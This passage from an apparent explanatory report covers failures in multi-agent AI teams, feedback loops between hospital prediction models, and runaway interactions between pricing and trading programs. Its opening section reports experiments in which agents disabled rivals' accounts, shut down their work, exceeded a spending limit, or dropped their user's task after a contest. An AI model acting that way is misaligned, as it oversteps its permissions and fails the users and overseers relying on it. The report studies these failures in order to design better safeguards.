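Some of these failures already look temporary. *MASLab* (2025) found that when a team of agents ran on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, more than half of its failures on two of three tests were answers in the wrong format. Newer models rarely have that problem. Anthropic's results also improve from one model generation to the next, both in merging code and in pooling scattered facts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expects developers to train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Such training could reward an agent for the group's result, which might fix problems such as failing to share a decisive fact.

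Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough, because capable people also fail when their organisation is badly designed. The scattered-facts experiment partly supports this view. Most groups failed at problems their members could solve alone, so they did not lack the skill. Mythos 5 still fell well short of a single fully informed agent.

The results of another Anthropic experiment are harder to interpret. Anthropic told three agents, each unaware of the others, to rewrite the same program in three different languages. The agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that shut down their rivals' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, a large improvement over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, where most runs ended by force or never settled. But agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and a more capable agent can do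 that faster. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest and the losers gave up the task their user had set, so a truce is not necessarily what the users wanted.

Stronger models will probably remove most format errors and much of the duplicated work, and they may get better at asking for missing information. But they cannot recover a fact that a summary left out unless they can reach the source. They may also exceed a limit they can see, as the crediting agents did, and a company that allows thousands of credits a day will notice even a small rate of breaches. Enforcing the limit in software is therefore more reliable than waiting for a stronger model.

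### Choosing a design

One agent is the sensible default when each step depends on the last and the material fits in its context window. Several agents are worth testing when they can work on parts of the task separately, as in financial research or a search for security flaws. A fair comparison between the two gives the single agent the same total budget as the team. Copies of one model often make the same choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name.

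A designer may also use separate agents so that only one can open confidential records. Ma and colleagues' results show that this separation protects the records little if the agent with access hands over whatever another agent requests. Each request has to include the original requester's permissions.

Software should enforce any limit that it can calculate from a record, such as money, permissions, the number of requests or the maximum dose of a drug. For the broadband company, the rule is:

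allow a credit only if credits so far + this credit ≤ $100

The software must check the total and record the credit in one step. Suppose the cap is $100, the customer has already received $65, and two agents are each about to issue a $30 credit. If both check before either pays, each calculates a total of $95, and the customer ends up with $125. A company without a shared record could instead divide the cap, giving each of three agents $33. This keeps the total under the cap without communication between the agents, but it blocks a single $40 credit that would have been reasonable.

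In one Anthropic experiment, agents competing for a shared service with limited capacity sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the service accepted 117. A rate limit on each agent would have prevented most of that traffic, regardless of the agents' instructions.

Instructions remain useful for things that software can't calculate, such as when to apologise or which of two explanations is more convincing. Software can only partly check some other limits. For example, two hospital agents might each order a permitted litre of fluid for a woman in the emergency department. Software can add up the two litres, but how much her kidneys can handle depends on her condition. The software should pause the second order until a doctor decides.

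A check is most valuable just before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, a signature or a message to a customer. In the discount workplace, the decision became distorted in 96 runs. Later agents caught 60 of these, including 35 caught when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. An agent making such a check needs the original record as well as the summary. If the team depends on one early summary, as the sales team did, that summary should also be checked separately.

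A refusal should also apply to every agent, so that another agent cannot resubmit a credit that finance has rejected. The designer should then test each check on legitimate requests as well as bad ones.

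## Keeping predictions valid when tools change each other's data

Agents on one team can interfere with each other within minutes. Hospital prediction models can do so over months or years, because each one changes how doctors treat patients, and developers later train and test other models on those patients' records.

### How a prevented death misleads the next model

Suppose the kidney predictor flags the woman in the emergency department. The doctor stops her ibuprofen and chooses a safer antibiotic, which prevents a kidney injury that would have led to her death. Her record now combines a dangerous pattern of symptoms and blood results with a good outcome. This is label inversion, a change in a recorded outcome because a deployed model led someone to prevent it. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.)

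A developer then uses the hospital's records to train a model that predicts death. Suppose 1,000 earlier patients had the same pattern. Without the kidney predictor, 200 of them would have died, but its alerts saved 60. The records therefore contain 140 deaths, and the new model estimates the risk for patients with this pattern at 14% instead of 20%.

Those records are accurate, and the 14% is correct as long as the kidney predictor keeps running and doctors keep acting on its alerts. But if the hospital switches the kidney predictor off, the true risk returns to 20% while the mortality model still predicts 14%. Doctors might also treat a patient less urgently because of the lower score, and so withdraw the care that had reduced the risk.

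A model can mislead itself in the same way if developers retrain it on records from its own use. In an example from Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors treat a share of such patients equal to the risk score, so that a score of 50% leads them to treat half. Then:

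recorded risk = 0.5 − (0.4 × risk score)

The original score of 50% produces a recorded risk of 30%. A model retrained on those records gives a score of 30%, so doctors treat fewer patients and the recorded risk rises to 38%. With further retraining, the score and the recorded risk both settle at about 36%. The score then matches the records, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 14 percentage points.

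A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a patient with severe lung failure and a prior stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors offer a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so patients like this one go without it and die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%. The deaths would also enter the training data of every other mortality model built from the same records. According to *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues), this feedback can eventually produce a model that predicts its own earlier outputs instead of what happens to patients.

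Some tools remove labels altogether. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates the use of three models at Stanford that flag blood tests with predictable results. If a doctor cancels a flagged test, there is no result to show whether the model was right. A similar tool for creatinine would leave the kidney predictor with fewer inputs and fewer confirmed injuries to train on.

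Doctors' treatment decisions inverted labels in patient data long before hospitals had AI. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* gives the example of a doctor who recognises a high-risk patient, orders extra fluids and prevents the injury, so the patient is labelled as uninjured. It warns that neither internal nor external validation can detect the resulting bias. A deployed model can increase this bias because it prompts the same response to the same pattern in every patient.

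### Two simulations of label inversion

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tested these effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted kidney injury or death after admission, and the researchers set each one to catch 90% of cases.

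The researchers simulated doctors' responses to these predictions by changing the recorded outcomes according to an effective intervention rate, the share of correct alerts that lead staff to prevent the outcome. They tried rates from 5% to 75%. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the main results.

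| Simulated use | Published loss |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once on records from its own use | 9–39% of specificity |
| Developers build a mortality model after a kidney model has been in use | 8–15% of specificity |
| A kidney model and a mortality model run together | 1–28% of effective accuracy |

These losses are relative. A fall in specificity from 0.60 to 0.48, for example, is a loss of 20%.

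For the retraining test in the preprint, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained the mortality model after each one. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose predictions had changed nothing. This is the 39% loss in the table, and it comes from a period when specificity was low to begin with. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a 5% intervention rate and to 0.41 at 50%.

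Performance fell during the first two or three retrainings and then levelled off. That pattern doesn't support a claim as strong as Akhil Vaid's warning, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, that a naively deployed model can "eventually render itself useless".

Some of the loss may come from simulated neglect rather than prevented deaths. The researchers also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model had correctly cleared, so they changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of those cleared. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model catches 90 of them. If its specificity is 60%, it also clears 540 of the 900 survivors. An effective intervention rate of 5% then removes about 4.5 deaths from the record (5% of 90), while neglect adds about 5.4 (1% of 540). At this rate, the lowest one, neglect could therefore change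 as many labels as prevention does. This would help explain why ten times as much prevention made the average loss only about one and a half times as large.

To see how one model affects another, the researchers simulated the use of a kidney model at Mount Sinai and then trained a new mortality model on the altered records. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Use of the kidney model changed 18 of those 404 labels from death to survival at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 185 at a rate of 50%. The mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the lower rate and to 0.54 at the higher rate. At the higher rate, it would give 460 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 370.

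The number of inversions follows almost directly from the assumptions:

404 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 18

404 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 182

The simulation treats every prevented kidney injury as a prevented death. Many patients with failing kidneys die of the illness that damaged them, so a real kidney model would probably prevent fewer deaths at the same rate. But sepsis and pneumonia models would prevent others, and Vaid and colleagues point out that these effects add up.

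The size of the specificity loss is also uncertain. Specificity fell five percentage points after the first 18 inversions, but only four more after another 167. When a model has to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity depends heavily on a few patients who died despite low scores, so part of the initial drop could be chance. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the mechanism, but the new mortality model overestimated it. A hospital should therefore check which way its own model errs before correcting it.

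The bleed detector is less exposed than the sepsis and kidney predictors because treatment cannot change whether blood was present when the scan was taken. The detector can still affect other models, for example if more patients with severe bleeds survive because a radiologist reads their scans sooner.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects in a simulation based on CHARTwatch, a tool that has predicted patient deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers estimated the effective intervention rate at about 10%, near the bottom of the range that Vaid's team tried.

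They then used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed the model's AUROC by less than two percent, although the losses accumulated. At a rate of only 5%, Vaid and colleagues had found a drop of 9.5% after one retraining. The studies used different patients and models, so we can't tell from them which figure is more typical. But CHARTwatch is the better guide to how often an alert prevents harm, because its rate comes from real alerts.

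### When both models run together

The table's last row, on two models running together, needs the most caution. In that simulation, the kidney and mortality models made predictions at the same time, and staff acted on them in random order. Once staff had acted on one prediction, the researchers counted the other as invalid because the patient's condition might have changed. They defined effective accuracy as the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct.

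When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, 118 of 23,053 kidney injury predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, the numbers rose to 5,841 and 6,962. Effective accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for mortality.

Most of that fall follows from the definition. If each model made 23,053 predictions, about 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions became invalid. Removing those shares at random, without regard to whether the predictions were right, gives:

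kidney model: 0.45 × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 0.34

mortality model: 0.49 × (1 − 0.302) ≈ 0.34

These figures are within about 0.01 of the reported results. The simulation therefore calculates how often two models would interact if every action made the other model's prediction worthless. It does not measure how often an action actually does this. The setup also included a dummy third model and had staff act on false alarms, and both increased the number of invalid predictions.

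Actions prompted by one tool can affect another tool's prediction to very different degrees. If a sepsis alert leads the nurse to check the woman's temperature more often, her kidney risk is unchanged. If it leads the doctor to order an antibiotic that harms the kidneys, the earlier kidney score is too low. Fluids might lower her risk of death from 40% to 35%, leaving the old mortality score slightly out of date but still useful.

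To replace the assumption with a measurement, a hospital would need to record:

- both tools' scores, with the time of the data behind them
- whether a clinician saw each alert, and what they had planned to do before seeing it
- which treatment the patient then received, and when
- both scores again after treatment, using new data
- the outcome, and an estimate of what it would have been without each tool

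That estimate is the hardest item because nobody can observe it for a single patient. It requires data on comparable patients who did not have one or both of the tools.

No hospital seems to have published such a study of two predictors. The CHARTwatch evaluation covers only one, but it has a useful comparison group. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the evaluation compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions, before and after the tool's introduction, with 8,470 on specialist wards that had no alerts. Researchers could use a similar design to check whether a second predictor's accuracy changed only on the wards that received the first tool.

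### Why a successful tool can look inaccurate

Label inversion can make a tool look worse even if nobody retrains it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) used a published hospital model and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients who deteriorated tended to have lower scores than those who did not. This happens when staff successfully treat nearly everyone with a high score, so most of the remaining bad outcomes occur among patients the model did not flag.

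A hospital that saw only the falling score might retrain the tool or switch it off. But some declines are genuine. ACP Internist reports that one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts when COVID-19 changed its mix of patients. A hospital has to work out how much of a fall comes from success and how much from the tool getting worse.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without a tool. The tool flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100, and its alerts lead staff to prevent deterioration in 30 of those 60.

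| Measure | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 850 | 40 of 850 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

Ansari and colleagues correct the recorded figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the tool prevented. In this example, it prevented them in 3% of all patients and flagged 15%, so:

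corrected positive predictive value = 20% + (3% / 15%) = 40%

corrected sensitivity = 1 − 40 / (70 + 30) = 60%

The 3% has to come from somewhere other than the tool's apparent accuracy. The method separates the tool's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on patients. Suppose the share of patients who receive the treatment rises from 10% to 20% after the hospital introduces the tool, and the treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 30 percentage points. Then:

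share of patients in whom the tool prevented deterioration = (20% × 0.30) − (10% × 0.30) = 3%

The estimate of the treatment's effect is the least reliable part of the correction. Sicker patients are more likely to receive treatment, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Researchers have to adjust for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and they can never prove that they have included it all. In this example, overestimating the benefit by five percentage points makes the corrected positive predictive value about three points too high.

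The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction, that the outcome is yes or no, and that the tool affects staff only through its alerts. A sepsis predictor that recalculates every 15 minutes and shows its score on a screen does not meet the first and third assumptions.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes another method, which adds up evidence of prediction errors over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The method can work without fully correcting for the bias from treatment if that bias stays constant. But the paper also uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model may delay the alarm, so the method may be slowest on wards that rely on the tool most.

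### When another tool also prompts treatment

A second tool can make the first look better than it is. Suppose the hospital adds another predictor, which leads staff to save 10 of the 40 patients whom the first tool missed. The records now show 30 missed cases instead of 40. Together, the two tools have prevented 40 of the original 100 cases, so 60 remain. If an analyst applies the correction without allowing for the second tool, the first tool's sensitivity appears to be:

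1 − 30 / (60 + 40) = 70%

It is still 60%. The first tool has received credit for patients whom only the second one found.

Ansari and colleagues correct the calculation in two ways. They estimate the combined effect of everything that has increased treatment since the first tool arrived, which here restores the total to 100 cases. They also take the number of missed cases from records that predate the tools, which restores the 40. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones even when another tool or a new blood test prompted the same treatment.

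This solution depends on old records, and it could hide the decay that a hospital wants to find. Suppose the patients change and the first tool now misses 60 cases, while still catching 60. Its true sensitivity is 50%. An analyst who still uses the old figure of 40 missed cases would calculate:

1 − 40 / 120 ≈ 67%

The tool's corrected sensitivity has risen from 60% to 67% even though the tool has become worse. Ansari and colleagues kept the model's performance constant in these simulations, so they tested whether the method avoids false signs of decay but didn't test whether it detects real decay when several tools are running. A hospital with several predictors should therefore not rely on this correction alone.

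### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | Statistical cost | Ethical or practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log which predictions staff acted on | Finding labels that may have changed | A matching treatment may have had another cause | More recording for staff, and closer scrutiny of their decisions |
| Reissue predictions after treatment changes | Outdated scores for current patients | Leaves the training data unrepaired | More tests and more alerts |
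| Exclude treated patients | Retraining | Removes many of the high-risk cases | The new model may serve the sickest patients worst |
| Add treatment as an input | Retraining | A useful treatment can appear to raise risk | Staff may draw the wrong conclusion about the treatment |
| Withhold the tool from a random group | Retraining and monitoring | Leaves fewer patients to learn from | Some patients go without a useful warning |

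Vaid and colleagues emphasize logging most because several other remedies depend on it. They say hospitals without suitable records would have to stop using their models until they had a better way to deliver predictions. That seems excessive for a tool that is helping patients. A hospital could keep using its models while it starts logging, and treat the earlier records as uncertain.

A log of alerts and treatments cannot by itself show whether an alert influenced the doctor's decision. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that a doctor may have chosen the recommended treatment anyway, or may have chosen it but never had it carried out. If the sepsis and kidney alerts both arrive before the doctor changes an antibiotic, the doctor should be able to credit both or neither in the log. Asking for a reason after every alert would take too much time,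 so the hospital could ask only for a limited period, much as the Toronto researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts.

Reissuing predictions protects the current patient. Vaid and colleagues recommend new predictions from every relevant tool after each change in treatment, and warn against producing them in batches every few hours. But a new score needs new data. If the doctor gives an antibiotic at noon and the kidney predictor recalculates at 12:05 using the morning's creatinine, the new score will contain no new information about the patient's kidneys. Marking the old score as "before treatment" until the next blood result arrives may be more practical. Predicting over a shorter period, such as 12 hours instead of three days, also leaves less time for another tool to interfere, but few patients have the outcome that quickly, so the model is harder to train.

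Excluding treated patients is simple only if the hospital knows who they are. Without a log, developers may have to exclude everyone the tool flagged. Colacci and colleagues tried removing only the flagged patients who did not have the outcome, and concluded that this may help. But in the example of 150 flagged patients, their rule would remove the 30 whom staff saved along with 90 false alarms, and keep only the 30 who deteriorated. A new model could then learn that patients with the flagged pattern always deteriorate. Vaid and colleagues noted that exclusion also leaves even fewer examples of outcomes that are already rare.

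Adding treatment as an input keeps those patients in the data. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that models often associate blood-pressure drugs with higher risk because people who take them tend to be at higher risk already. Developers can set the drug's effect to the value found in trials, but this makes the model's other predictions less accurate. The paper proposes one model for the patient's initial risk and another for the effect of later treatment changes. This seems sound where good trials exist, as they do for blood-pressure drugs, but a hospital is less likely to have trial results for a mixture of fluids, antibiotics and closer monitoring.

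Vaid's team tested a simpler version, an input recording whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction. Retrained models relied too heavily on it and did worse on new patients. Neither adding this input nor excluding patients fully repaired the damage, and neither made a noticeable difference to the new mortality model when the kidney model often prevented deaths.

### Withholding a tool from some patients

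A randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors do not see the tool's score provides labels that the tool has not changed. These doctors can still use every treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain that flagged patients who went untreated are not a valid substitute for this group. Doctors may have left those patients untreated because they looked healthier than their scores indicated.

One study calculated how many women should be left out when a model is used to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. If this withheld group is too small, the next version of the model will be inaccurate, but a larger group leaves more women without the benefit of the current version. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave best sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3% of women. The calculation uses partly synthetic data, and its figures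 imply at most a few dozen extra cases in the withheld group, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population.

Small hospitals would have to withhold the model from a larger share of their patients. Under the researchers' assumptions, the best size for the group that goes without it grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger needs a group only 10 times larger. Hospitals that share a model could therefore withhold it from a smaller share of patients by pooling their data.

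*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the hold-out set. Choosing individuals at random gives the most representative data, but it denies them a possible benefit without their consent. Choosing whole hospitals or regions lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but it makes care depend on where a patient lives. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated model may be less accurate for everyone else.

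The researchers argue that random selection may still benefit the population most, since without it every patient eventually gets a less accurate score. This argument is persuasive when the tool helps each person only a little, but much weaker for a sepsis alert that has been shown to save lives. Chislett and colleagues accept that serious risk may rule out withholding the tool even from volunteers. Ansari and colleagues add that the ethical problem grows as a tool becomes part of standard care.

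The best time to withhold a tool is at its launch, when nobody yet knows whether it helps. A hospital that cannot introduce the tool in every ward at once could choose the order at random and keep the waiting wards' records for comparison. Doctors who move between wards may apply what they learned from the alerts to patients in wards without them, so the comparison works better if staff stay in one ward.

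Later, a hospital could compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this idea to models that keep changing. The comparison withholds no alerts, but its result applies mainly to patients near the threshold, who may benefit least. A second tool that sends alerts at about the same risk level would also confuse the comparison.

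Withholding is harder with several tools. If a hospital withholds each of four tools from an independently chosen random 5% of patients, only one patient in 160,000 goes without all four. The hospital could withhold all four from the same people, but that would concentrate the risk on them. It is usually better to decide which tools count as part of normal care. If a hospital intends to keep its kidney predictor, for example, it can train a mortality model on patients whose care includes that predictor, provided that it records which version was running and rechecks the mortality model whenever the predictor changes.

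Few makers seem to plan for any of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. Before buying a predictor, a hospital should ask for the plan, including how the maker will retrain the model and which other tools' effects it will account for. Records from before the launch are also worth keeping, because the hospital cannot recreate them once its doctors act on the alerts.

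## Stopping runaway reactions between automated systems

A prediction model and the records it changes can affect each other over months. Pricing and trading programs can react to each other within days or seconds, and each response may be bigger than the last.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

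In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the prices every day until he worked out the rule behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

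Each round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a price doubles in about three days. Over ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from about $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. A climb from near those prices would have taken about 51 rounds, so the programs may have run unchecked for seven weeks.

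If one seller multiplies the other's price by *a*, and the other multiplies the first's by *b*, then:

price after n rounds = starting price × (a × b)^n

Prices grow without limit if a × b is above one, stay level if it equals one, and shrink towards zero if it is below one. With more sellers in the loop, all their factors multiply together. Neither factor on Amazon was dangerous by itself. A test of bordeebook's program against a competitor with a fixed price of $100 would have produced a price of $127.06 every time.

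Many responses also have a fixed part, such as a seller who charges $20 plus half the rival's price. If *g* is the combined factor for one trip round the loop and *c* is the fixed part, then:

new value = g × old value + c

When *g* is between −1 and 1, the value settles at c / (1 − g). For the risk score that developers kept retraining on its own results, *g* was −0.4 and *c* was 0.5, so the score settled at about 36%.

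A price ceiling stops the growth even if the product of the two multipliers stays above one. Suppose bordeebook's program charges 1.270589 times profnath's price or $200, whichever is lower. Once bordeebook's price reaches $200, profnath's settles at $199.66 and both stop rising. One ceiling is enough because each price depends on the other. The ceiling doesn't correct the pricing rules, so both sellers would keep asking about $200 until someone intervened. The program should alert someone when its price reaches the ceiling.

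### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The official account comes from a joint report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Share prices had been falling all day amid bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

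The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume often indicates how much selling a market can absorb, but it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and try to hold little at any moment, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In the roughly 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

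A simplified model shows why this was risky. Suppose other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, the program sells *S*, and traders resell each of its contracts *k* times. Then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + S × (1 + k))

The factor for one trip round this loop is 0.09 × (1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of times traders resell each contract. If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, they settle at nearly 2,000. Above about ten resales, the factor exceeds one, and sales grow until the program runs out of contracts or something else stops it. A fixed maximum per minute or a lowest acceptable price would have broken the loop.

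Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. At that moment an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new price by auction. The E-mini began to recover soon afterwards, and by 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to its earlier level.

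The pause did not protect individual shares. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Some trading firms had left placeholder offers to buy at one cent, and automatic sell orders matched with these offers after the better ones disappeared. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Other programs had spread the selling from futures to shares by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares at the same time, so a pause in the futures market alone came too late for the shares.

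### The dispute over what caused the crash

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the emphasis on the large seller. It said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the official figures support the second point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. If the whole sale took 20 minutes, as CME said, the program sold the other 40,000 at about 5,700 a minute. The market then recovered while the program was selling about twice as fast, so the sale alone cannot explain the fall.

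Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had access to every trader's account records, then studied the high-frequency traders in *The Flash Crash*. They identified 16 such accounts from their trading on the three previous days, along with a larger group of slower market makers, who also bought and sold throughout the day. They measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, and tested whether the relationship changed during the crash. It changed for the market makers but did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders as prices fell.

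Despite this finding, the high-frequency traders may still have made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. But on all four days, the two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while during the fall long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Programs that behaved as they did on an ordinary day could not absorb that much. Testing any one of them on the previous days' trading might have revealed nothing wrong.

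In 2015 the US government charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing (placing orders with no intention of trading, in order to mislead others) and said this had also contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) tested this claim on the full record of orders, timed to the millisecond. Large sell orders had built up at prices far from the current one, as the charges described, but such orders had almost no relationship with later price movements. The researchers concluded that the spoofing was unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain it. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish that the spoofing caused the crash.

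Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the published data. Reports of some trades in a large S&P 500 fund became increasingly late from about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the five-second pause, the system started to label these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. It is unclear whether the pause, the labels or both helped. The researchers call their evidence on this preliminary.

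Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, emphasises the links between markets. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), he writes that prices for the same stocks on different exchanges drifted apart before the crash because the firms that normally trade between exchanges had slowed down. The large seller could then find buyers only in a smaller market, and received an estimated $99 million to $230 million less than it should have. Yueshen regards the seller as a victim and says the true cause is still unknown.

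The large sale remains the best-supported trigger. The fall also depended on thin demand, a selling rule that responded to volume, and other programs that resold what they had bought or withdrew from the market.

### When safeguards got in each other's way

The next large test of the markets' safeguards came on 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese share prices. By then US exchanges had price bands, which stop a security from trading too far from its recent average price and pause trading in it for five minutes if it stays at the limit. They also had a market-wide circuit breaker, which would pause trading in all shares if the S&P 500 fell 7% below the previous day's close.

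Exchange-traded funds suffered most. Each fund holds a basket of shares or other assets, and investors trade the fund's own shares on an exchange. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the price falls below that value, they buy the fund's shares and sell the assets in its basket, which brings the two prices together.

That morning, several safeguards made this harder. The E-mini, which firms use to estimate share prices before the market opens, reached its 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened many shares late because people helped set its opening prices on volatile days. Only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there had opened on the exchange by 9:35, according to an SEC staff note reprinted in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A rule against aggressive short selling (selling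 borrowed shares) also took effect in more than 2,000 securities, which could have hindered firms that wanted to buy a cheap fund and sell its holdings short.

A firm that cannot price or sell the shares in a basket takes a risk when it buys the fund, so it offers less or withdraws. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares that traders offered to buy or sell near the current price was more than 90% below normal. Some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings and reached their own price limits. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted at least one pause in 302 of 1,569 funds. Across all securities, 471 were paused a total of 1,278 times, an average of nearly three each, so trading often resumed and soon stopped again.

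The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, although the largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8%. The official index used prices from each company's main exchange, and a share that had not opened on the NYSE still counted at Friday's closing price. Suppose shares making up 70% of the index have fallen 8% and the other 30% have not opened. The official index then shows a fall of only:

0.70 × 8% = 5.6%

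The index's actual low was 5.2% below Friday's close. A cautious opening procedure had fed old prices to the control meant to protect the whole market.

It is harder to establish how much the pauses themselves distorted the funds' prices. Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that pauses followed a surge in trading and a withdrawal of offers, so they were partly a result of the disorder. They also found that trading was more likely to pause in funds that moved closely with the S&P 500. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, blamed trading rules rather than the design of the funds, though it thought the price limits had worked. ICI has an interest in defending the funds because its members sell them, but the unused circuit breaker supports its complaint that the rules did not fit together. After its own review, the NYSE set out changes including longer pauses while buy and sell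 orders remained unbalanced and a check of the price bands before trading restarted.

### Old and new code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 started with an error inside the firm, not a reaction between firms. Knight, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven.

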